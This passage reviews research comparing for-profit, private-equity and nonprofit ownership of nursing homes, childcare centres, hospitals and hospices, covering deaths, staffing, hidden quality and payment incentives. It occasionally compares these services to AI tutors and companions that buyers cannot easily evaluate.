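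Private equity funds have unusually strong reasons to raise profits quickly. Gupta and colleagues explain that a fund's managers earn most of their money from a 20% share of the gain when they sell a company, typically after three to seven years. The company takes on most of the debt that pays for its purchase. In 2007, for example, the Carlyle Group bought the nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's real estate for $6.1 billion, so the homes then had to pay rent. ManorCare entered bankruptcy in 2018, unable to cover its rent and interest.

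The main study of private equity purchases of nursing homes, by Gupta and colleagues (2024) in the *Review of Financial Studies*, covers 1,674 homes bought in 128 deals. It includes 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays in these homes and in other for-profit homes used for comparison. The researchers left out nonprofit homes because these may have goals besides profit. The study therefore compares private equity with other for-profit owners and doesn't measure the effect of nonprofit ownership.

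Private equity firms tended to buy homes with low ratings, so the researchers compared each home's changes after its purchase with changes at other homes over the same years. The share of patients who died during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes were admitting healthier patients than before, with fewer cases of dementia and depression, so deaths should have fallen.

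To allow for this, the researchers added the distance method, using how far each patient lived from the nearest private equity home and the nearest other for-profit home. The estimated rise in the death rate was now about 2 percentage points, or roughly one extra death for every 50 patients. This is 11% of the average death rate of 18%. Gupta and colleagues calculate that private equity ownership caused about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years, but this assumes the estimate applies to all Medicare patients in these homes, including those whose choice did not depend on distance.

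| Outcome after a private equity purchase | Before-and-after comparison | With the distance method |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during the stay or within 90 days | up 2% | up 11% |
| Patients whose mobility got worse | up 6.2% | up 3% (weak evidence) |
| Patients who developed pressure ulcers | up 8.5% | no clear change |
| Patients whose pain increased | up 10.5% | up 8.3% (not statistically significant) |
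| Amount billed per stay | down about 3% | up 8% |

The direction of the effect on deaths is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points, and Gupta and colleagues' other analyses mostly give estimates between 1.8 and 4.3 points. Without adjustments for patients' health and background, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.9 points. If patients' distance from private equity homes were random, removing the adjustments should make little difference, so patients who live near these homes may be slightly sicker to begin with. Gupta and colleagues note that the change is within two standard errors, so it could be chance.

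Two other checks support their conclusion. The researchers pretended that each purchase had happened a few years earlier than it did, and found no significant rise in deaths after the false date. This suggests that the homes were not already becoming more dangerous. They also looked at the five largest deals, in which private equity firms bought chains that were already big and stayed about the same size. Deaths rose after those deals too, so the effect doesn't seem to come from small homes joining large chains.

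### Staffing, longer stays and sedation

After a purchase, nursing assistants' hours fell by about 3%, or just under four minutes per patient per day. Nursing assistants provide most of the direct care, such as helping patients move and cleaning to prevent infection. The hours of licensed practical nurses, who have more training, also fell by about 3%. The hours of registered nurses, the most highly trained, rose by about 10%, possibly because regulators watch their staffing levels closely.

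These cuts are too small to explain most of the rise in deaths. Gupta and colleagues use an earlier study of minimum staffing rules in California to estimate that losing this much time from assistants and practical nurses would raise the death rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, roughly an eighth of the rise they found.

Some patients may also have stayed too long. A longer stay brings in more revenue, and Medicare pays the full cost of the first 20 days, after which patients pay part of it. After a purchase, the chance that a stay lasted more than 15 days rose by four percentage points, but the chance that it lasted more than 35 days changed little or not at all. Only lower-risk patients stayed longer, and there is no evidence in the study that they benefited. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the longer stays may have contributed to the deaths, though they did not show that the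 patients who stayed longer were the ones who died.

The death rate rose by about two percentage points among both lower-risk and higher-risk patients, although the estimate for higher-risk patients is too imprecise to rule out no effect. In relative terms, deaths rose by 14% among lower-risk patients and 8% among higher-risk ones. Gupta and colleagues stress this difference and think lower-risk patients may depend more on attentive everyday care, but the percentage increase is larger for lower-risk patients because fewer of them die in the first place.

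Sedating residents is another way for a home to manage with fewer staff, which could be why Weisbrod found heavier sedative use in for-profit homes. An early draft of the private equity study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021), seemed to offer much stronger evidence. It reported that going to a private equity home raised a patient's chance of taking antipsychotic drugs by 50%. Medical guidance discourages these drugs for older people because they are linked to higher mortality. The draft suggested that homes might be using them partly to make up for the loss of nurses, and estimated that the drugs and the staff cuts together could explain about a third of the extra deaths.

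The paper's August 2023 revision no longer includes the antipsychotic finding. It gives no estimate of how private equity affects the use of these drugs, only the averages, which were 9% of patients in private equity homes and 10% in the others. The homes had different patients, so these averages can't show whether private equity changed the use of the drugs, but the 50% figure is not reliable. The link between staffing and sedation may also depend on the type of staff, since *Relationship between Nursing Home Staffing and Health Outcomes Revisited* (2024) reports that registered nurses' hours and nursing assistants' hours have different relationships with antipsychotic measures. If sedation does not account for the extra deaths, most of them remain unexplained.

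After a purchase, homes spent more on management fees (up about 6%), rent (up 77%) and interest (up 224%), while their reported profit did not change. Ratings and staffing fell more in homes that had large debts and other liabilities before the purchase. They also fell more in homes bought by funds that specialised in health care, which may know better where to cut costs. Gupta and colleagues found no clear difference between purchases by newer funds and by older ones, which should be under more pressure to sell soon. Debt may therefore be an important part of the problem, and nonprofits can also borrow heavily.

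### Studies that found little or no harm

Huang and Bowblis (2019), in *Private equity ownership and nursing home quality*, used the distance method to study long-stay residents in Ohio. Gupta and colleagues report that the study covered the years 2005 to 2010 and private equity purchases of five chains, and that it found little evidence that quality fell. However, Huang and Bowblis did not study deaths, and long-stay residents may fare differently from patients in rehabilitation for a few weeks.

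*Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared long-stay residents nationwide in 302 homes that private equity firms had bought with those in 9,562 other for-profit homes. After a purchase, costs rose, and residents made more emergency visits and had more hospital stays for conditions that good routine care can often keep under control. The study compared results before and after purchase but did not use the distance method, so unrecorded changes in the residents could explain some of the difference.

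The effect may also depend on local competition. Gupta and colleagues describe a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta in which private equity ownership increased nurse availability in more competitive markets and reduced it where a few homes dominated.

Braun, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared private equity homes with homes under other types of owner, including nonprofits, in a sample of 11,470 homes. They found no significant differences in staffing, COVID-19 cases or deaths from any cause, but the private equity homes were less likely to have a week's supply of N95 masks and medical gowns. Gupta and colleagues cite this study and another from the pandemic, by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, and summarise the two as finding that private equity homes did as well as others or better.

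These results weaken the case that private equity homes are always more dangerous, but they don't contradict the earlier rise in deaths among short-stay patients. Braun, Yun and colleagues compared homes at one point in time rather than before and after a purchase. The virus also hit some places much harder than others. Gupta and colleagues left the pandemic out of their study partly because private equity firms may have bought homes in places that later had unusually many or few infections.

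### Would banning for-profit homes help?

Even if nonprofits provide better care, replacing for-profit homes with them could leave some residents worse off. Cho and Zhu examine this in a November 2025 draft by simulating a ban on for-profit homes. They use a mathematical model of how residents in California choose nursing homes and how homes set prices and staffing.

Cho and Zhu find that nonprofits provide more nursing but charge more and serve wealthier residents, while for-profit homes take more people on Medicaid. In their model, nonprofits value each extra day of care they provide at about $33 beyond any profit it brings, which leads them to lower their prices and quality slightly so that they can serve more people. Their quality is still higher because they avoid competing directly with cheaper for-profit homes and attract residents who care more about quality. If this is right, much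 of the quality gap comes from the customers nonprofits choose to serve rather than from the ban on paying out profits.

Market positioning can't easily explain the results from Minnesota, where homes can't compete on price. It could still matter in California and other states where homes set their own prices for residents who pay for their own care.

Cho and Zhu simulate two kinds of ban on for-profit nursing homes and measure the effect on consumer surplus, the value residents get from their care beyond what they pay for it. If the for-profit homes close, the median result is a gain of about $1.3 million a year because quality rises a lot, but residents lose overall in about 45% of the scenarios. In every scenario, far fewer people on Medicaid get a place. If nonprofits take over the for-profit homes instead, only slightly fewer people on Medicaid get a place, but prices rise to cover the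 nonprofits' higher costs, and the median result is a loss of about $2.7 million a year. Cho and Zhu think even these figures are too favorable to the bans, because the simulations ignore the cost of the changeover and assume that a planner sets prices and quality in residents' interests.

The calculation may still undervalue better care. Cho and Zhu infer how much residents value quality from the homes they choose. If families can't see much of that quality, as the theory of contract failure assumes, their choices will not fully reflect what it is worth to them. Nonprofits' costs are higher partly for reasons that families may not see. A day of care for a resident on Medicaid costs a nonprofit about $40 more than it costs a for-profit, and Cho and Zhu attribute about three-quarters of the difference to aspects of quality that their data do not measure, such as better equipment and accommodation.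 The model also leaves out any effect on deaths. Access would still be a problem, though, because many people on Medicaid will lose their places if for-profit homes close and nobody takes them over.

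## Childcare: quality that parents cannot see

In childcare, a parent chooses and pays for a service that a small child receives. A two-year-old can't report that lunch was poor or that nobody talked to her all morning. Her parents see little of the day, and staff may behave differently while a parent is in the room (Cleveland, 2008, *If it don't make dollars, does that mean that it don't make sense?*).

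A school that buys an AI tutor for its pupils, or a son who buys an AI companion for his ageing mother, has a similar problem. Pupils can say whether a tutor is fun but may not notice that it explained fractions badly, and the mother may not remember what her companion told her. The software can record every conversation, but someone still has to read the records to judge its quality.

### Do for-profit centres save on what parents can't see?

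Morris and Helburn (2000) tested this with 1993 data on about 400 centres, half of them for-profit, in parts of California, Colorado, Connecticut and North Carolina. *Can consumers detect lemons?* (Mocan, 2006) describes the fieldwork. Two trained observers spent a day at each centre and scored 746 classrooms in total, usually two per centre. They rated about 30 items, from furniture and naps to how staff talked to the children, on a standard scale from 1 (inadequate) to 7 (excellent).

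For-profit and nonprofit centres had similar average scores in every state except North Carolina, where nonprofits did better. Morris and Helburn suspected that the similar averages hid a difference, because a for-profit centre could score well on things that are cheap to provide and that parents notice, such as a friendly greeting at the door, and badly on more important things that parents don't notice.

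The hidden features in Morris and Helburn's test included the quality of meals, how teachers supervised play and how they used language, according to Leviten-Reid (2010) in *Organizational Form, Parental Involvement, and Quality of Care in Child Day Care*. For example, some teachers spoke to children only to correct them. Morris and Helburn found no sign that for-profit centres were saving on these features, except in North Carolina, which had lax rules on quality.

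Mocan used the same data but classed an item as hidden if at least 10% of parents ticked "don't know" when surveyed about it. In preschool rooms, the hidden items included meals, naps and helping children to reason, while the visible ones included room layout and arrival times.

This method measures parents' confidence rather than their knowledge. For infants and toddlers, it classed discipline and teachers' behaviour with children as visible, although parents are not there for most of either. Mocan reports very similar results when the items were sorted by judgement instead.

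Mocan's figures cast doubt on the exception for North Carolina. With staffing and several other differences held constant, for-profit centres there scored 1.01 points lower than nonprofits on visible items and 1.04 points lower on hidden ones. (These figures are for centres without a spotless entrance, a very articulate director or extras for parents such as free coffee. Mocan estimated the effects of those features separately.) In California the gaps were about half as large, and again nearly equal. For-profit centres in these two states seem to have been worse on both visible and hidden items, whereas Minnesota's for-profit nursing homes fell behind mainly on less visible outcomes.

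### Can parents recognise poor care?

For-profit centres would have little reason to maintain quality on the visible items if parents misjudged those too. Mocan compared the observers' scores with those of 3,490 parents. The parents gave their children's classrooms an average of 5.5 out of 7, while the observers gave 4.3.

On most items, parents' ratings rose with the observers' scores up to about the middle of the scale and then levelled off. Parents could apparently tell bad classrooms from mediocre ones, but not mediocre ones from good ones. Mocan calculates that improving care from mediocre to good cost $243 to $324 per child per year in 1993 dollars. A centre can't easily recover that from parents who don't notice the improvement.

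It is less clear whether parents rated hidden items less accurately than visible ones. In Mocan's averages, they overrated visible items by 1.3 points and hidden ones by 1.1. But a 1995 magazine article about the same study, which Exchange Press (2026) has put online, reports that parents came closer to the observers' ratings on things they could easily see. Mocan's average for hidden items may be too low. He defines hidden items as ones many parents could not rate, yet he counts about as many ratings for them as for visible items. If he entered each "don't know" as a zero, parents who did rate the hidden items were more generous than his average suggests.

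Parents also looked for clues to quality, and often misread them. A very articulate director was a sign of a better centre, but parents at nonprofits read too much into it, which raised their overestimate of hidden quality by half a point. Centres that received public money tied to higher standards were somewhat better, but parents underrated them. Parents who dropped in unannounced overrated their centres more than other parents did. Parents could learn nothing further about quality from fees.

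Parents did not use for-profit status to judge quality, even though it was associated with lower quality in two of the four states. This is the most important finding for the theory, because in Glaeser and Shleifer's model buyers pay a higher price for the nonprofit label. Without that higher price, a nonprofit has to find the money for better care elsewhere or offer the same quality as its competitors.

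In *The Market for Child Care*, an earlier summary of his research, Mocan (2002) reported that nonprofits with very clean reception areas tended to provide worse care in ways parents couldn't see, as if they too were using appearances to impress parents. The published figures don't support this, because the difference is small, well within the margin of error, and almost the same for the aspects of care that parents can see.

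### Chains, churches and parents on the board

Nonprofits and for-profits have similar averages, but types of centre differ widely. Morris and Helburn divided for-profits into chains and independents, and nonprofits into six groups. Leviten-Reid reports that three types had lower hidden quality in preschool rooms: for-profit chains, nonprofits run by churches, and community agencies serving poor families. Cleveland adds that public centres, independent nonprofits, and centres affiliated with a church but not run by it were among the better centres.

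Churches sponsored about a fifth of the centres in the sample, enough to pull down the nonprofit average. This helps explain a result by the economist David Blau, which Cleveland also describes. Blau used the same data but compared for-profits only with independent nonprofits, those without substantial public funding or federal regulation. The for-profits were significantly worse, even after he adjusted for staffing and many other characteristics.

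*For-profit/nonprofit differences in center-based child care quality* (Sosinsky, Lord and Zigler, 2007) used data from a federal study that followed children from infancy until just before school. Nonprofit centres paid their staff more than for-profit centres did and, for most age groups, employed better-educated staff. For toddlers and preschoolers, they also had lower staff turnover, fewer children per adult and warmer, more responsive caregiving.

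When Sosinsky and colleagues divided the preschool centres by type of ownership, nonreligious nonprofits generally did best and for-profit chains worst. Religious nonprofits and independent for-profits fell in between, though not on every measure. Even after the researchers adjusted for family background, staff and ratios, chains gave less positive care to children aged four and a half. They found no such effect at age three, so the result is only suggestive.

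Other studies are less clear about chains. In Mocan's analysis, national chains scored no lower than other for-profits once he adjusted for staffing and the children they served. Leviten-Reid describes an older study in which chains offered better activities than independent for-profits did.

Who sits on a centre's board may matter as much as its legal form. Leviten-Reid used 1998 data to compare 69 for-profit centres, 73 independent nonprofits and 41 parent cooperatives in Canada. Centres where parents held a majority on the board were significantly better, but cooperatives as a group were not. Morris and Helburn had similarly found that care that parents cannot see was better in preschool rooms at centres where at least a quarter of parents came to the last meeting. Involved parents may learn things that others miss, or good centres may attract parents who like to get involved.

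### How much of the gap remains after adjustments

Canadian research has found a more consistent nonprofit advantage than American research. *An economic perspective on the current and future role of nonprofit provision* (2007) draws on four Canadian data sets, in which nonprofit centres scored 7.5% to 22% higher on quality than for-profit centres. Adjusting for the centres' resources narrowed the range to 7.5% to 15%.

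In *The nonprofit advantage*, Cleveland and Krashinsky (2009) found a particularly strong nonprofit advantage in "thick" markets but none in "thin" ones, after adjusting for money, staff and the families served. A thick market has enough demand to make it worthwhile for a nonprofit to offer better care than its competitors, and a thin one doesn't. New Brunswick may be a thin market. Cleveland describes it as having low incomes, low childcare prices and very similar quality in nonprofit and for-profit centres.

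Cleveland's own study of Toronto gives the most detail on subsidies. It covers 644 centres that the city ran or paid to take subsidised children. City staff visited them unannounced each year and scored them on a checklist, and Cleveland converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Commercial centres with preschool rooms got 72% of their revenue from subsidies for poorer families, compared with 40% at nonprofits. Nonprofits received more in grants for wages and buildings.

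The table shows how many points higher nonprofits scored than commercial centres, before and after Cleveland adjusted for spending on teachers and the share of subsidised children.

| Age group | Overall quality, unadjusted | Overall quality, adjusted | Interactions with staff, unadjusted | Interactions with staff, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | 6.1 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| Toddlers | 5.5 | 1.7 (not significant) | 5.7 | 1.4 (not significant) |
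| Preschool | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| School age | 1.7 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 3.6 | 3.8 (weak evidence) |

After these adjustments, about four-fifths of the preschool gap in overall quality remains, compared with about half of the infant gap and less than a third of the toddler gap. Cleveland cautions that the adjustments may remove too much. If a nonprofit spends more on teachers because it has no owners to pay, the extra spending is part of the effect of ownership.

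The Toronto figures give only weak support to the idea that for-profits save mainly on features parents cannot see. Cleveland takes the wider gap in interactions as a sign that for-profits fall furthest behind where parents see least. But the gap was wider still for toys and materials, which parents can easily see, at 13 points in toddler rooms and 10 in preschool rooms.

Subsidies don't explain the whole gap in American studies either. Cleveland cites a study of 227 centres in five cities that separated those with government funding from those without. Nonprofits scored higher in both groups.

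Researchers have studied location less. Blau's result held when he compared centres within the same postcode, so better neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain all of it. Cleveland did not adjust for location in Toronto, although centres in two outer districts scored one to five points lower than the rest. More than half of the nonprofit centres were in school buildings, compared with 7% of commercial centres.

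Regulation seems to narrow the gap, but the evidence is thin. North Carolina was the only one of the four American states with such weak rules, so something else about the state could explain its results. Toronto's gap looks smaller than those elsewhere in Canada, which Cleveland tentatively attributes to the city's extra inspections. Mocan doubts that stricter rules raise average quality, because many centres break them and the things they govern have only a weak effect on quality. He and his colleagues estimated that a centre would have to cut its ratio from 5.4 children per adult to 1.6 to improve from average to good. Rules could still close the gap by getting rid of the worst centres.

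Higher standards also cost money. *The Child Care Industry* (1995) reports that centres with public funding tied to higher standards had variable costs 19% above those of other centres. Toronto's city-run centres scored highest, at 93 in preschool rooms against 86 for nonprofits and 80 for commercial centres. Cleveland lacked the budget figures to show how much of their lead was due to spending.

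### Investor-owned chains since 2025

Most of this research is decades old and covers few large chains. The biggest commercial chain in Cleveland's Toronto study had nine centres, so the study provides little evidence about companies such as ABC Learning, the Australian chain that later collapsed. Large chains now provide much more of the care. In the United States, Primrose, Bright Horizons and KinderCare together served about a million children in 2022, according to figures cited by the Buffett Early Childhood Institute.

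In December 2025, the Education Policy Institute (EPI) analysed new government figures on nursery staff in England. Private nurseries, 43% of which belong to a chain, had staff turnover of 16%, compared with 6% in state-funded nursery schools. Only 11% of staff in private nurseries had a degree-level qualification, against 41% in school-based nurseries, yet private nurseries charged the highest average fees. EPI concludes that private nurseries are more likely to offer lower quality, but the figures measure staffing, not the care children receive. EPI also compared private nurseries with schools rather than nonprofits, and did not adjust for funding or location.

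In Canada, for-profit centres account for 57% of the net growth in licensed childcare places since 2022, and large chains for a quarter of it, according to Future of Good's 2026 article *What The Guardian can teach Canada*. The article also describes a 2025 University College London study of English nurseries backed by private equity. Inspectors rated 8% of those in the poorest areas "outstanding", compared with more than 27% in the richest. This shows that the companies' nurseries differ a lot in quality, but not that other owners would do better in the same poor areas. Finding out what the new owners changed would require a study of nurseries before and after they were bought, like the one Gupta and colleagues did for nursing homes.

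Linda Smith, the Buffett institute's policy director, thinks the debate over ownership distracts from the shortage of places and low staff pay. She points to the American military's childcare programme, which she helped design. The military used public money to pay for better-trained staff without charging parents more, and by the time she left, all its centres had national accreditation. Her example shows that money can improve quality, but the programme also had no investors to pay, so we can't tell from it whether the funding or the absence of investors mattered more.

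## Hospitals and hospices: small average gaps and payment by the day

On average, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals differ little in quality. If a ban on paying out profits protected quality wherever buyers can't check it, nonprofit hospitals should be clearly better, because hospital patients often can't judge their care any better than nursing-home residents can. Someone under anaesthetic can't tell whether the surgical team washed their hands, and a patient who develops an infection a week later may never learn where it came from.

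### Deaths in nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

In 2002, P. J. Devereaux and colleagues pooled 14 American studies of hospital deaths. They found that the risk of death was 2% higher in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones, according to *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of systematic reviews. If 50 in every 1,000 patients died in nonprofits, 51 would die in for-profits. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 3.8%, so the true difference could be close to zero. A study of births at 243 hospitals found a 9.5% higher risk of death in for-profits.

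In separate meta-analyses, Devereaux and colleagues found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profit dialysis centres and 19% higher payments for care at for-profit hospitals. Payment results varied widely between studies, so the 19% is only a rough average.

Karen Eggleston and colleagues (2008) examined 31 studies of American hospitals to find out why their results differ. Whether a study found more deaths or complications at for-profits than at nonprofits depended on its data source and the years and region it covered. The pooled result also depended on which studies it included. Many of the studies covered some of the same hospitals, so a meta-analysis could count one hospital several times.

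The size of the gap also depends on what researchers adjust for, as *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* shows for about 400,000 dialysis patients. After the usual adjustments for factors such as age and time on dialysis, patients at nonprofit centres had 4% fewer hospital admissions. Adjusting for region and for how long the centre had had the same owner cut the gap to 2%. It disappeared once the researchers also adjusted for whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. But this last step left out more than 120,000 patients, presumably because their records lacked that information, so the comparison no longer covered the same people.

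Some results favour for-profits. In *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, 6.26% of heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits. However, patients treated at for-profits were more likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

### What changed when hospitals converted or payments rose

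Following the same hospitals through a conversion avoids some of these problems. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not convert. Profit margins improved more at the hospitals that converted. Relative to the other hospitals, their death rates did not rise, and neither their use of recommended treatments nor their share of poor patients fell.

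These results fit the theory that nonprofits already behave much like firms. Mark Duggan (2000) tested that theory in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, using a Californian programme that began paying hospitals more if they treated many poor patients. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals both responded by taking on more of the poor patients who had become profitable. Government-owned hospitals hardly responded, because local governments cut their own funding when the extra money arrived, which left these hospitals little to gain. Duggan found no sign that the extra spending improved poor patients' health, and concluded that managers of nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than managers of for-profit ones.

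Duggan's finding is a problem for Hansmann's argument, since managers who can't keep a surplus for themselves may still want one to pay for a new wing or build up reserves. Malani and colleagues, who reviewed the health-care evidence in 2003, were less sceptical about nonprofits. They judged that theories based on altruism fitted the evidence best, but warned that very few studies could distinguish between the competing theories.

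### Private equity purchases

Private equity firms have bought more than 200 American hospitals. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, followed 51 of these hospitals and 259 similar ones for up to three years before each purchase and three years after it. They counted complications that Medicare regards as preventable, such as falls and certain infections, in about 4.8 million hospital stays.

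Complications rose by 25% at the private equity hospitals relative to the others. Because these are rare, this is roughly one extra complication for every 2,200 stays. Falls rose by 27%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins, rose by 38%, although the hospitals inserted 16% fewer of these lines. Infections after surgery doubled at the private equity hospitals and declined at the others, but there were too few operations to rule out chance.

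A change in record-keeping is unlikely to explain the increase. Hospitals can't charge Medicare more for these complications, and may lose money if they report too many. The patients don't seem to have been sicker, either. They were slightly younger than before, relative to patients at the other hospitals, and fewer were poor enough to qualify for Medicaid. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found a similar shift among women giving birth. At hospitals bought in 66 private equity purchases, the share of births covered by Medicaid fell by 12%.

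Deaths are harder to interpret. Slightly fewer patients died in the private equity hospitals after the purchase, but the difference was gone by 30 days after discharge. The hospitals had also begun to transfer more patients elsewhere, and deaths after a transfer don't count toward the first hospital's total. Kannan and colleagues caution that the purchases may not have caused the changes, because private equity firms don't choose hospitals at random.

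Kannan, Bruch and others published a follow-up in 2025 on emergency departments and intensive care units. It compared 49 private equity hospitals with 293 others and covered more than seven million emergency visits (HealthDay, 2025). Medical Economics reports that after a private equity purchase, salary spending in the two kinds of unit fell by 16% to 18%, and deaths in emergency departments rose by 13.4% while they fell at the other hospitals. Song told Harvard Medical School that in these units "cutting staffing often means cutting the capacity to take care of people".

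The researchers found no significant difference in deaths in intensive care, where staffing also fell. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that both emergency departments and intensive care units transferred more patients after a purchase, especially sicker ones. These transfers may have hidden some deaths in intensive care. They also make the rise in emergency department deaths more worrying, since they should have reduced deaths there.

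Other studies of private equity found no harm, or even a benefit. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, which covered more than 21 million Medicare patients, found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.4 percentage points after a purchase. It found no significant change for the other four conditions studied. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the hospitals were admitting healthier heart-attack patients. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* reports that patients of doctors' practices made 1.4% fewer emergency visits after a purchase, with no significant change in hospital admissions.

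So private equity purchases look worse than ordinary conversions, but the studies measured different things. Joynt and colleagues looked at deaths and recommended treatments rather than falls or infections. Kannan and colleagues also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of an ordinary hospital stay. Joynt and colleagues might have found more harm if they had counted falls.

### Doctors, inspectors and insurers

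The average gap may be small partly because hospitals' work is seen by people who can recognize good care. A family doctor who sees several patients return from the same hospital with infections can send the next one elsewhere. The hospital's own doctors also have professional standards, and probably much the same training whoever owns the hospital.

The gap would also be small if doctors rather than patients benefit from a hospital's nonprofit status, as Pauly and Redisch proposed. Malani and colleagues explain that doctors might have more control at a nonprofit because it has no investors with a reason to learn enough medicine to challenge the doctors' decisions.

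Accreditation may improve the worst hospitals. Many American hospitals qualify for Medicare payments by passing inspections from an accrediting body such as the Joint Commission, a nonprofit. But nursing homes are inspected too, and they still show a clear gap between nonprofits and for-profits, so inspection can't fully explain why the gap among hospitals is small.

Insurers know more than patients because they see thousands of bills. Medicare can compare hospitals' complication rates and pay less to those with bad records. Publishing the results may also help. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* reviewed 22 studies of whether deaths changed when hospitals' results became public. Deaths fell in 12 and rose slightly in one, while the rest had mixed or insignificant results.

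These protections have limits. Falls and infections increased at hospitals after private equity firms bought them, even though the hospitals still had doctors, inspectors and Medicare's penalties. A daughter who buys an AI companion for her father has no such protections unless a regulator or a large buyer, such as a health insurer, checks the product for her.

### How hospices earn money from longer stays

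Hospices care for people whom doctors expect to die within about six months. Nurses and aides visit patients, usually at home, to relieve pain and help with daily needs. In return, patients give up Medicare coverage for treatment that might cure their terminal illness or prolong life.

Medicare pays hospices for each day a patient is enrolled, whether or not anyone visits. MedPAC's *Hospice services* (2026) reports that the average payment was about $191 a day in 2024, and that patients receiving ordinary home care got about four visits a week, each lasting just under an hour. Hospices are therefore the closest parallel in the care sector to an AI service that earns more when its users stay. The length of a patient's enrollment is best compared to the number of months someone keeps a subscription, because a hospice earns nothing extra from a longer visit.

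A hospice does most of its work just after a patient enrols and just before they die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Medicare pays $180 a day, an ordinary day of care costs $130, and the extra work at the beginning and end costs $2,000 in total.

| Length of stay | Payment | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $3,600 | $4,600 | loss of $1,000 |
| 40 days | $7,200 | $7,200 | break even |
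| 200 days | $36,000 | $28,000 | gain of $8,000 |

Half of the patients who died in 2024 had spent 19 days or less in hospice. On these numbers, a hospice would lose money on most patients and depend on the few who stay many months. Medicare now pays a lower rate after day 60, which reduces the gain from a long stay but doesn't remove it.

A hospice can tell which kinds of patient tend to stay longest, though nobody can reliably predict how long an individual will live. Patients with neurological conditions, including dementia, stayed 169 days on average in 2024, compared with 51 days for cancer patients. A hospice can also keep a patient enrolled fairly easily. Two doctors normally have to certify that the patient is likely to die within six months, but after the first 90 days the hospice's own doctor can renew the certification alone, as many times as necessary.

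Medicare also caps its total payments to each hospice. The cap in 2026 is $35,361 multiplied by the number of patients, which covers an average stay of about 178 days at the ordinary rate. The cap applies to the hospice as a whole, so short stays can offset long ones. MedPAC calculates that if half of a hospice's patients stay for 30 days, the other half can stay for an average of 335 days before the hospice has to return any money.

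### Who stays longer, and what families report

Melissa Wachterman and colleagues (2011) compared for-profit and nonprofit hospices using a 2007 national survey of 4,705 patients. About 17% of patients at for-profits had dementia and 34% had cancer, compared with 8% and 48% at nonprofits. For-profits still had longer stays after the researchers adjusted for patients' diagnoses and other differences. The median stays were close, at 20 days in for-profits and 16 days in nonprofits, but 7% of patients at for-profits stayed for more than a year, compared with 3% at nonprofits.

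MedPAC's recent figures show a much larger gap in average stays.

| | For-profit hospices | Nonprofit hospices |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay, 2024 | 120 days | 71 days |
| Average stay with a neurological condition, 2024 | 194 days | 129 days |
| Cost per day, 2024 | $147 | $214 |
| Profit margin on Medicare patients, 2023 | 13.7% | −1.3% |

The average stay at for-profit hospices is 69% longer than at nonprofits overall, and 50% longer among neurological patients. Differences in diagnosis therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. For-profits may also be enrolling patients with the same diagnosis, such as dementia, at an earlier stage of the disease.

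The cost figures do not show that for-profits give each patient a third less care, because long stays contain more of the cheaper days in the middle and many nonprofit hospices belong to hospitals that charge them a share of the hospital's overheads. But MedPAC describes a 2025 study by Soltoff and colleagues in which nonprofits spent more per day on direct care than any type of for-profit, mainly because they spent more on nurses.

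Families rate nonprofit hospices somewhat higher than for-profit ones. After each death, Medicare surveys a relative or other carer about care, including pain relief and whether help came on time. According to MedPAC, Anhang Price and colleagues found that nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to score at least three percentage points above the national average, and less likely to score that far below it. Soltoff and colleagues found higher average scores at nonprofits in a later period. In both studies, for-profit chains generally did worse than other for-profits.

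Only 29% of carers responded to these surveys in the latest period, and fewer than half of hospices had enough responses for Medicare to publish their scores. Ratings are high almost everywhere. At the median hospice, 82% of carers gave 9 or 10 out of 10.

A longer stay isn't necessarily a sign of bad care. More than a quarter of hospice patients who die enrol only in their last week, which is probably too late for them to benefit much. GeriPal, a website by clinicians who care for older people, says for-profits are very good at enrolling people with advanced dementia, and calls longer stays a good thing "to a point". The average stay alone can't show whether a hospice has reached that point, just as usage figures for an AI companion can't show whether its users need it.

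California's state auditor found signs of widespread hospice fraud in Los Angeles County, including dozens of hospices in a single building and unusually long stays. By June 2025, Medicare had reviewed claims from 668 hospices in four fast-growing states and expelled 122 of them.

### Did for-profit hospices save money and harm patients?

The strongest evidence in favour of for-profit hospices comes from *Dying or Lying?* (Gruber, Howard and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 10.9 million Medicare patients with Alzheimer's disease or another dementia. It used a version of the distance method that limits distortion from differences between neighbourhoods, comparing people in the same postcode who were diagnosed before and after a for-profit hospice opened or closed nearby. The study had many openings to draw on because the number of for-profit hospices rose from 624 in 1999 to more than 3,300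 in 2019, while the number of nonprofits barely changed.

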